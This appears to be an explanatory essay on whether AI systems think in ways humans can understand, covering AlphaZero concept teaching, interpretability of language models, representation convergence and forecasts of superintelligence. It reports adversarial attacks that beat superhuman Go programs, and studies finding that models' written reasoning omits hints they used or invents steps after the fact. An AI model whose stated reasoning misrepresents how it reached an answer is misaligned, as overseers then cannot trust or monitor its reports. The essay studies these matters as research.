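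In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to attack a knight. This tempts Black to chase the bishop away with a pawn, and the bishop then drops back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The seemingly pointless detour weakens the black king's defences by drawing the pawn forward, so several moves later White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still gain an advantage. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Strong players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing a queen, but the way these ideas fitted together surprised the grandmaster.

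Other ideas were harder to teach. One was to play for space while a pawn down instead of hurrying to win the pawn back. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle on this idea, but rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance in a later puzzle because Black's rook could defend the extra pawn. AlphaZero had judged that the rook would be badly placed defending the pawn. Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster did not learn the concept, and suggest that more examples might have helped.

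I count the eight successes as weak evidence that the ideas were new but learnable. Only four grandmasters took part, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. They could have checked this by giving some participants random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student program, but they didn't. The other five concepts can't be classified, because a few puzzles and limited study can't show that someone could never learn an idea.

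The teachability filter further limits what the study can show. It discarded nearly all the candidates before any person saw them. Many were probably useless, but the filter would also have removed any idea that was important to AlphaZero's play and very hard to teach. If any of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond human understanding, they are more likely to be among the discarded candidates than among those that passed. The study can therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but not how much.

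The filter also used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. Because that version has the same design and way of learning, it might quickly absorb something that a person would find baffling, as Schut and colleagues note. This possibility makes the eight successes a little more impressive, since nobody had selected those concepts for being easy for humans. But the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network, and AlphaZero may store others in a more complicated form.

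### What amateurs know and superhuman programs don't

Machines can lack knowledge too. Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

It won by getting KataGo to form a ring around a small group of opposing stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger and lost the whole ring at once. Human experts have learned to do this without a computer's help and can consistently beat several superhuman programs this way.

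In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of fixing the weakness. KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the trick to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But a newly trained attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version, with KataGo searching far fewer positions per move.

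Tseng and colleagues also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The last attacker still won 42% of games at the high setting. A new attacker won 81% when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the training gave some protection. They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind caused the weakness, but it lost 78% of its games to an attacker using a version of the ring trick. All three defences made attacks harder to mount, but none stopped them. Programs released since then may be harder to beat.

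The ring trick is another idea that was surprising in detail. People needed a specially trained program to find it, but they understood it easily and can teach beginners to defend against it. Tseng and colleagues say that the best Go programs fail to represent a shape that amateurs readily learn to recognise.

This also qualifies the rule that people can predict a smarter agent's success without predicting its moves. KataGo will almost certainly beat a professional who plays normally, but its overall strength is a poor guide to the result against an opponent who has studied its weaknesses.

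### Why games may mislead

Rao objects that skill at Go is evidence only of skill at Go, and what people have learned from Go programs may likewise not show that they could learn from machines in other fields. Go has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and each game ends in a clear win or loss. A professional can find out within minutes whether an unusual move works by trying it against the program. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because they could check the value of a concept more easily than in science or medicine. If a machine produced an unfamiliar theory of a disease, doctors might need years of trials to find out whether it was worth learning.

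Games also involve no unknown facts, such as the physics that the medieval householder would have needed to understand an air conditioner. A Go player knows every rule that could affect the result, and even the strangest strategy is a series of legal moves. A machine working in biology might rely on a mechanism that no human has observed. People might still learn about it, but their success in learning from Go programs is little evidence either way.

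People also knew a lot about Go before AlphaGo appeared. Rulebooks for the game date back to at least the sixth century, and generations of experts had refined its strategy. In a younger field, or one where experts rarely find out whether they were right, a machine's ideas might be much further from what people already know.

In some ways, though, games make learning from a machine look harder than it needs to be. The grandmasters saw sequences of AlphaZero's moves without explanations, and couldn't ask why their own ideas were worse. A language model can answer questions and invent easier examples, although its explanations may be wrong. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero while they study.

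Time may be the larger obstacle outside games. Shin Jinseo can spend ten hours a day learning from a machine about a single game whose rules never change. Doctors and engineers have other work to do, and by the time they learn the machine's ideas, those ideas may have changed again.

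## Do AI systems represent the world as people do? The evidence from inside the models

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero had to work out its ideas mostly from its moves. Researchers can also look inside a model for the concepts it uses. People can name any concepts that have counterparts in human thought and follow reasoning built on them. They would have to learn the others from scratch, and if they couldn't, that would cast doubt on the "no alien concepts" conjecture.

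### How researchers read a network

Language models, like AlphaZero's network, turn their input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. Researchers can record every number exactly and change any of them, which no biologist can do with a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it as a paradox that we know everything about the arithmetic but very little about what it accomplishes.

One obstacle is that a single artificial neuron usually has several unrelated functions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. To get around the obstacle, they trained a second network to imitate much of the model using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They worked out what a feature stands for by looking at the passages of text that activate it. If these all concerned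 Texas, they labelled the feature "Texas". They then traced how the features affect each other.

The labels and traces are guesses, so the researchers test them by interfering with the model. Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the trace suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model also had a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, but the experiment shows that it used an intermediate idea that people would easily recognise.

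In another test, Claude read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although nobody had mentioned it. When researchers suppressed those features, Claude asked about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem, and a doctor could follow the reasoning in both cases.

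### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Examples like these concern one model at a time. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader claim, that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the paper's analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of one world, and better models supposedly recover more of that world.

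Two models' lists of numbers can't be compared entry by entry, because they differ in length and the entries mean different things. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represents most similarly. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common,

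s = |A ∩ B| / k,

where A and B are the two sets of neighbours and k is ten. If the lists for a picture of a lighthouse share two items, that picture scores 0.2. The average over all the pictures is the score for the two models. Identical neighbours would give 1, and random ones about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models about which items are similar, even when the vision models had never trained on text. But the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that of the ten items each model represented as most similar to a given item, fewer than two on average were the same. The researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

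"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect AI models to converge on similar representations of the world. Few representations work well for a great many tasks, so fewer are suitable for general models. Larger models are better at finding the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. These pressures might also push models towards human concepts, since people have to cope with the same world. In one encouraging case, language models trained only on text represent colours at distances from each other that closely match how similar the colours look to people.

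The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a related reason. Most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away. To predict what a gas will do to a piston, for example, you need its pressure and temperature but not the position of every molecule. If the world determines which summaries are useful, very different minds should learn many of the same ones, including human concepts such as "tree".

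### Neighbours, distances and fifteen million pictures

Some later results favoured the hypothesis. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent whole passages. They trained a program to translate one model's embeddings into another's without showing it the same passage in both. For many pairs of models, more than 95% of the translations were closer to the correct embedding than to any of about 8,000 others. This would be impossible if the two models had arranged the passages in unrelated ways.

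Jha and colleagues also report similarities of up to 0.96 out of 1 between the translated and correct embeddings, but that figure is less informative. For one pair of models, a simpler method scored 0.83, the same as the new program, even though it matched passages little better than chance. On that pair, the new program identified the right passage 84% of the time for the kind of text it was trained on, but only 1% for medical records. It matched the medical records perfectly for other pairs, so how much two models share depends on the models and the subject.

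*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the original evidence was an effect of the models' size. Larger models represent inputs with longer lists of numbers, which look more similar by chance on some measures. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. With more pairs to compare, a high best match is more likely to occur by chance.

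To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so they no longer match the pictures, and recalculate the score many times. They find the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, then replace the real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ. If τ is 0.4, a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure. On a measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. This suggests that as language models improve, they become more like vision models in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

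The agreement about neighbours is rough too. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour for a car because it is the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched much larger collections. With more to choose from, a vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The agreement score for one such pair fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't explain the whole drop.

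When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between vision and language models held steady regardless of the collection's size. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 250 words, which suggests that missing information doesn't fully explain the difference. The trend towards greater similarity may also have stalled, because the newest language models do better on reasoning tests without becoming more like vision models.

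These results weaken the claim that all good models come to represent the world in the same way, but they don't show that any model represents it in a way people can't understand. A mechanic and a painter also sort cars differently, and either could learn the other's system. But an engineer who knows that a model has a category for cars still knows little about which cars it will treat alike, and could make bad predictions by assuming that it groups them as people do.

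### Do the models agree with people?

Most of this research compares machines with each other, and they could all agree yet still differ from us. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares models with people directly. Five language models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten aspects of meaning. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, but size explained only about 16% of the variation. Space stood out most from the other aspects in the people's ratings, while animacy, or whether something is alive, stood out most in the models'. Because the models' ratings are written output, a model that imitates human writing well could match people's ratings whatever went on inside it.

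*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used language models' internal representations to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The representations differed from human judgments on some visual properties. A system that learns about objects only from text could easily have such gaps, and they aren't evidence of a strange new concept.

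*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that two systems can have similar internal structures without representing the same thing. A family tree and a map of a river's tributaries, for example, can have the same shape. Experiments like the one with Dallas are therefore important, because they show what a representation does in the model, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

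Arithmetic is a good place to look for unfamiliar thinking because people know how they do it. Most people learn at school to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum must end in 5, which Claude has in effect memorised, as people memorise their addition tables. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so combining the rough estimate with the exact last digit gives the right answer without carrying.

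When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1, but the trace showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues say the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. It learned the explanation from text by people who carry the 1, while its own method developed because that method produced correct answers.

Claude also uses the last-digit path outside arithmetic problems. The feature for "6 plus 9" is active when Claude predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. Few people would think to date a reference by addition, but the method is easy to understand.

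### Adding by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a stranger-looking representation of numbers in three other models. The models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps respectively. The 2-step dial shows whether the number is even, and the 10-step dial shows its last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a corkscrew shape, so the researchers call the representation a helix.

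A number a sits on a dial of size T at the angle 360° × a/T. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the dial of 10, 36 is at 216° (ignoring full turns) and 59 is at 324°. Together they make 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the position of 5. On the dial of 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

The models store each angle as a sine and a cosine, and could combine them with a formula from school trigonometry:

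cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models do this, but couldn't isolate the step. They have better evidence for the dials. When they replaced a model's own representation of a number with one calculated from the helix, the model kept most of its ability to add. Removing the helix hurt addition about as much as removing the whole representation.

One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, also represents the calendar with circles. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, asked it which month comes six months after August. A person might count through the months or picture August opposite February. Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

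These methods are hardly alien. Nobody seems to have predicted them in full, so their details were surprising, but a reader can learn them in a few minutes. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the dials to decimal digits, which also repeat every ten and every hundred. A model's methods would be harder to understand for tasks that people can't already do. Researchers knew what addition was before they looked for it in a model, but they would have no such guide to how a model solved a problem that had defeated every human expert.

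### Patterns in images that people can't see

Ilyas and colleagues found earlier evidence of unfamiliar features in 2019. They made adversarial examples by altering training photographs so that a program would mistake each one for something else, and then relabelled the photographs to match the mistakes. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. A second program trained only on this collection could still recognise many ordinary photographs correctly. The faint patterns that caused the first program's mistakes must therefore have carried real information about what ordinary photographs show.

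Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this work as evidence that networks use concepts that aren't obvious to humans. The work is the best evidence in this section for a difference in kind, but people can understand a pattern they can't see, just as they understand how bats navigate by echo. A pattern spread thinly across thousands of pixels may be harder to explain if it has no short description. People could then measure it and confirm that it predicts cats without ever understanding why.

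### What written reasoning reveals

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this reasoning is much easier than tracing features, but Claude's account of how it adds numbers shows that a clear explanation can be false. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude had started from a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to it, although the written steps looked like an ordinary calculation.

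In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this kind of omission happens. They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Both models they tested wrote their reasoning in readable English, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

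Reasoning can also become hard to read. In the same year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published reasoning in which OpenAI's model o3 used ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in ways that were hard to interpret. These uses might be a shorthand that people could learn, or they might mean very little.

Written reasoning may stay informative on hard problems, because a network can do only a limited number of steps before it produces each word, so in a long calculation it has to store some intermediate results in the text. But only the model needs to be able to read these results. Models start out writing like people because they learned from people's writing, and training that rewards only the final answer does little to keep them writing that way.

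### What human text can and can't explain

Human writing may also explain why models have recognisable concepts. People have already divided the world into states, diseases and months, and a model that learns to predict their sentences will pick up the same divisions. If so, we can infer little from the likeness about a system that learned some other way.

In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models for which this explanation mostly fails, because most had learned from molecules, materials or proteins and not from human prose. Some read a molecule as a string of symbols and others as the positions of its atoms, yet their representations were significantly alike. The more accurately a model predicted the energy of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the best-performing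 model.

Shared training data might explain the similarity between these models, though human prose can't. Models with the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same design did. For molecules very different from those in their training data, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information, which made them look more alike by some measures. Models can therefore agree because they have all failed to learn the same things. Edamadaka and colleagues also didn't test whether the models' representations matched the concepts of human chemists.

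Some of the similarity between language models has even less to do with understanding the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained models with random settings scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. Models with the same general design can look alike before they see any data. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, so human-like representations may be common even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

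### Finding what one can already name

Researchers are also more likely to find concepts they recognise. They can label a feature that responds to Texas within minutes, but may never label one that responds to a puzzling mixture of passages. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are a biased sample of what the model does. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the dial of 100 partly because people count in tens. On three of five other numerical tasks, their helix captured less of what the model used than a general statistical summary did, so the models may represent numbers in other ways that nobody has described. The search for AlphaZero's concepts had a similar bias, because the researchers discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another program.

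These successes show that models have some human-like concepts, but not what share of their concepts are human-like. The failures are just as hard to interpret, because Lindsey and colleagues' method could miss an ordinary thought for either of two reasons. Their second network imitates the original imperfectly, and the method doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on.

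Lindsey and colleagues say that even where the method works, the mechanisms behind simple answers are enormously complicated and their diagrams leave out most of the detail. Yampolskiy's worry about explanations too long to finish could therefore apply even to a model that used only concepts people have names for.

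## What the disagreement changes in forecasts of superintelligence

Whether advanced AI would think in ways humans cannot anticipate affects only some of the predictions in a forecast of superintelligence. It matters a great deal for predicting how an AI system will get a result, whether people will be able to follow its explanation, and which unsolved problems it will solve first. It matters much less for predicting whether a system will reach a known goal or whether its test scores will keep rising.

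### Predictions that need no theory of machine ideas

Under Vingean uncertainty, people can predict that a capable system will succeed without predicting what it will think of. In a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Williams recounts, someone asks an AI agent to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the agent turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. The scenario assumes only that the agent is determined to find a proof and that more hardware would help, so it applies whether the proof needs a new concept or a very long search.

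Some forecasts of harm don't require AI to think in ways humans cannot anticipate. Green's late October 2026 profile of Terence Tao, *Meet the 'Mozart of maths'*, quotes him warning of a serious risk that the internet or the American banking system will go down within about a year. Tao reasons that AI has become very good at mathematics, and that breaking into a secure server is quite like solving a hard mathematical problem. His forecast depends on AI's skill carrying over from mathematics to hacking, but the attackers could use tricks that every security engineer knows.

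People can also extrapolate a trend in performance without knowing how the system thinks, but their forecast will be right only if the trend continues. In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about the astronomer Johann Bode, who fitted a simple pattern to the known planets' distances from the Sun. The pattern correctly gave the distance of Uranus and then of Ceres, but it was far off for Neptune. It was a fluke based on about six data points.

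New concepts could affect such trends indirectly. If a system's scores have been rising because it applies known methods more widely, they may level off once it has solved everything those methods can solve. In the same interview, Patel asked how much people would gain if somebody applied every known technique to every open problem. Tao said nobody had the data to answer fully. In his experience, existing methods can usually solve about 80% of the problem in a top-journal paper, and the rest requires a new technique.

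### What Tao predicted in 2026

Tao's statements about the Riemann hypothesis are a useful case because he gave his reasons, which could soon be checked against a proof. In March he told Patel that mathematicians felt fairly confident a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected before. He contrasted this with the four colour theorem, which mathematicians proved by having a computer check an enormous number of cases and which still has no elegant proof.

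Tao compared the AI systems of the time to machines that could jump two metres high, let loose at night in a mountain range full of walls of unknown height. They had cleared the low walls. With their help, people had solved about 50 of the more than 1,000 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Nearly all of the 50 had attracted almost no published work, and a typical solution combined an obscure technique with another known result. AI then stopped finding solutions on its own, although three separate groups had tried leading models on every remaining problem. In systematic tests, an AI tool solved perhaps 1% or 2% of the problems it tried. He thought the machines couldn't jump part of the way up, hold on, and start the next jump from there.

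On this view, AI should solve neglected problems first and the most famous ones last. But Tao thought an AI might occasionally get lucky and find a "backdoor" into a prestigious problem that everyone else had missed. He could also imagine skilled people solving one of the great problems with extremely powerful AI tools.

Events over the summer seemed to support him. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. An essay from the same month, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

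In the slides for *Math 2.0*, a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao (2026) gives a different account of which problems AI solves. He attributes its success in mathematics to three features of proofs: people can check them objectively, they require no experiments, and there is a huge digital library of earlier ones to learn from. He calls AI's performance "extremely jagged" because it is much worse at tasks that lack these features. He also says that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation. Someone could use this account to predict that AI will do better at proofs than at politics without deciding whether it can invent concepts.

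Later that month, Tao spoke about the Riemann hypothesis on another podcast, and two accounts of what he said differ. According to Zador, he said that the problem was still out of reach, that solving it would take something beyond current AI, and that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Williams, however, reports that he speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. On either account, Tao didn't expect a proof in 2026, but Alpöge released one five weeks after the podcast.

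Few other forecasters did better. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that users of the forecasting site Metaculus were predicting a proof in about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier. Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a particular 40-day window, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The closest guess, "maybe 2029", comes from a speaker in *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem*, a garbled transcript of an interview with the founders of Harmonic, an AI company.

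If Tao thought a proof was as likely as not by 2050, and the chance was the same every year until then, the chance would be roughly 2.9% a year, or 0.3% for the next five weeks. The same method gives about 0.7% for a forecaster who said 2035. The proof would have been very surprising on either forecast, so it doesn't show that the Metaculus forecasters understood the problem much better than Tao did.

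### A worked forecast

A simple calculation shows how much a belief about new concepts can affect a forecast. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that some famous problem needs a new concept. If it does, she gives AI a 2% chance of solving it within a year. If it doesn't, she gives AI a 30% chance. Her forecast is

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.076, or 7.6%.

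A second forecaster agrees about what AI can do but thinks there is only a 30% chance that the problem needs a new concept. His forecast is

0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.216, or 21.6%.

They have the same opinion of AI, yet his forecast is nearly three times as high as hers.

Now suppose an AI solves the problem. Only 1.6 points of her original 7.6% came from the case in which the problem needed a new concept, so her probability that it needed one should fall from 0.8 to 0.016/0.076, or about 0.21. She can make this update before reading the solution.

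But the update takes for granted that AI is bad at inventing concepts, and a solution is also evidence against that. Suppose she had allowed a 10% chance that AI is as good at problems that need new concepts as at any others, so that it has a 30% chance of solving either kind. Her forecast would have been a little higher, at 9.8%, and a solution would have changed her beliefs like this:

| Possibility | Before | After a solution |
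|---|---|---|
| The problem needs a new concept, and AI is bad at inventing them | 72% | 15% |
| The problem needs a new concept, and AI is good at inventing them | 8% | 24% |
| The problem doesn't need a new concept | 20% | 61% |

Her probability that the problem needed a new concept now falls only to 39%. Her probability that AI is good at inventing concepts, whether or not the problem needed one, rises from 10% to about 30%. So she can't tell from a solution alone whether the problem was easier than she thought or the AI was more inventive.

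Reading the proof can give stronger evidence against the need for a new concept than for it. A problem needs a new concept only if every possible proof contains one, so a single proof built from familiar ideas shows that it doesn't. If the proof does contain a new concept, someone may still find another proof without it later. Experts have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If that judgement holds, most of the probability in the table's middle row should move to the bottom one.

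The two forecasters would need more than one problem to settle who was right. He gave the solution 2.8 times the probability that she did. But each problem that AI fails to solve in a year favours her by a ratio of about 1.18, because she would have given the failure a 92.4% chance and he would have given it 78.4%, so seven failures would outweigh one success. Successes get far more attention than failures, so someone who reads only the news will tend to side with him whether or not he is right. In OpenAI's October release, the model fully solved about 6% of the roughly 4,000 major problems it tried. That figure is closer to her forecast, although it comes from one large effort, not a year of trying.

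The calculation can also show when a forecast has changed for some other reason. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the chance on prediction markets that someone would settle the P versus NP question before 2028 rose within a week from 5% to more than 50%. A trader who used the figures above and became certain that no new concept was needed would still give only a 30% chance of it being settled within a year. To go above 50%, traders must also have decided that AI has become much better at solving hard problems of every kind. Mowshowitz thinks they overreacted, though he also thinks 5% was too low.

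### Which part of Tao's reasoning failed

Tao was right in March that a new connection between fields might be enough, since the proof seems to use one. The mistake was to conclude in October, from the problem's difficulty, that it was beyond current AI.

That step seems weaker if a forecaster keeps new connections apart from new kinds of mathematics. Tao had also told Patel that AI systems "excel at breadth", while human experts excel at depth. Finding a connection between distant fields requires breadth. A forecaster who took both remarks seriously might have split the 80% equally between a new kind of mathematics, with a 2% chance of success, and a new connection, with perhaps a 15% chance. The forecast would have been

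0.4 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.128, or 12.8%.

After a solution is found, the probability of a new kind of mathematics falls to about 6%, while the probability of a new connection rises slightly, to 47%. Grouping the two outcomes as "something new" hides the difference between them, which mattered most.

Tao also assumed in March that AI couldn't build on partial progress. The timeline in Alpöge's letter, as Mowshowitz describes it, runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the generalised Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. If each step used the ones before it, then Alpöge and Claude spent those six weeks building on partial progress, as Tao had said AI couldn't. But a skilled mathematician guided the early work, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to Claude, and Tao had specifically allowed for that kind of partnership.

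The lull in March was also weak evidence of a lasting limit. Patel pointed out at the time that once AI reaches a certain level, it can work on every problem at that level at once, which no human can do. This suggests that AI will solve problems in batches, with quiet periods between generations of models. Tao himself expected people to try again with better models and solve a few more. Forecasters who see a quiet period need to find out whether developers have run out of improvements or are between releases.

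The proof doesn't show that new concepts are unimportant. McBurnett reports that Alpöge himself thinks the real lesson is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty means "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, AI solved the problem without the ideas that would make the solution easy to understand. One proof is also weak evidence of how often this will happen. Some other famous problem might need a new concept, and current AI might fail at it for the reason Tao gave.

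### Do forecasts of superintelligence assume new kinds of thought?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a large deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

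An AI system would reach either milestone by matching the work of the best people, whether it used familiar ideas or ideas nobody could follow. So someone who rejects the notion of unimaginable machine ideas could still accept every date in the update.

New concepts could still affect when the milestones arrive. The best human AI researchers sometimes invent concepts such as the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. An AI that replaces them must either do the same or make so much progress in other ways that it doesn't matter. Suppose that inventing new concepts takes a tenth of a research team's time and that AI can't help with it. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so it goes about 5.3 times faster. However fast the rest becomes, the project can never go more than ten times faster. That limit would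 matter to a forecaster who expects a thousandfold speedup, but a tenfold speedup would be enough to compress a decade of progress into a year.

Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", in which he includes improving AI itself. His assumption is about testing rather than concepts. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that the skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

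Two studies from October 2026 give more direct evidence about AI research, and at first they seem to disagree. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 work on eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. They compared the model with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 human experts. The same agent did the coding throughout, so the comparison mostly measured judgement. The model used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts.

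Epoch AI, a research group, set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

The obvious way to reconcile these results is to suppose that AI is already better than people at choosing among known kinds of experiment, but much worse at thinking of something new. That would support the view that AI will have familiar abilities at unusually high levels. It would also mean that the limit in the calculation above is real.

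This reading is uncertain because the studies tested different models and used different standards of comparison. The experts in *TasteVal* attempted set tasks, while Epoch AI chose for comparison a method that had already succeeded. Many human researchers must have tried to improve training over the same period without finding anything as good. A fairer test of inventiveness would give several human teams the same budget and count how many reached even 15%.

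Epoch AI also tried two newer models that already knew about the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Since they knew the idea but couldn't get its full benefit, at least some of their difficulty was in making it work. The first two models may have scored low partly for the same reason, so we can't assume their scores only reflect a failure to invent the method.

### How wide is the human range?

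Many forecasts also depend on how quickly AI will go from the level of an ordinary person to that of the best experts. A common argument is that this will take almost no time, because the brains of the least and most intelligent people are nearly identical. On this view, the whole human range must be a narrow band among possible minds, and AI should cross it before anyone notices.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this argument. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look the same, although some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone building a car from scratch might conclude from these cars that once theirs reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as a rocket. But the slow cars may be slow only because something is broken, such as a fuel tank. A mechanic could repair one in an afternoon because nearly all the design work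 is already done, while the home-made car has none of that design and could take two centuries to improve. In the same way, the cleverest people may have a better copy of the same design as everyone else, so the gap in ability is little evidence of how hard the design is to improve.

She adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI became more capable than a dead person long ago, but that didn't mean it would soon surpass living people.

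Her other argument comes from evolution. Harmful mutations keep appearing as natural selection removes them. If these mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, people would vary about as much as they do now whether a better mind was easy or hard to design. That variation would therefore not be evidence of how hard it is to design one.

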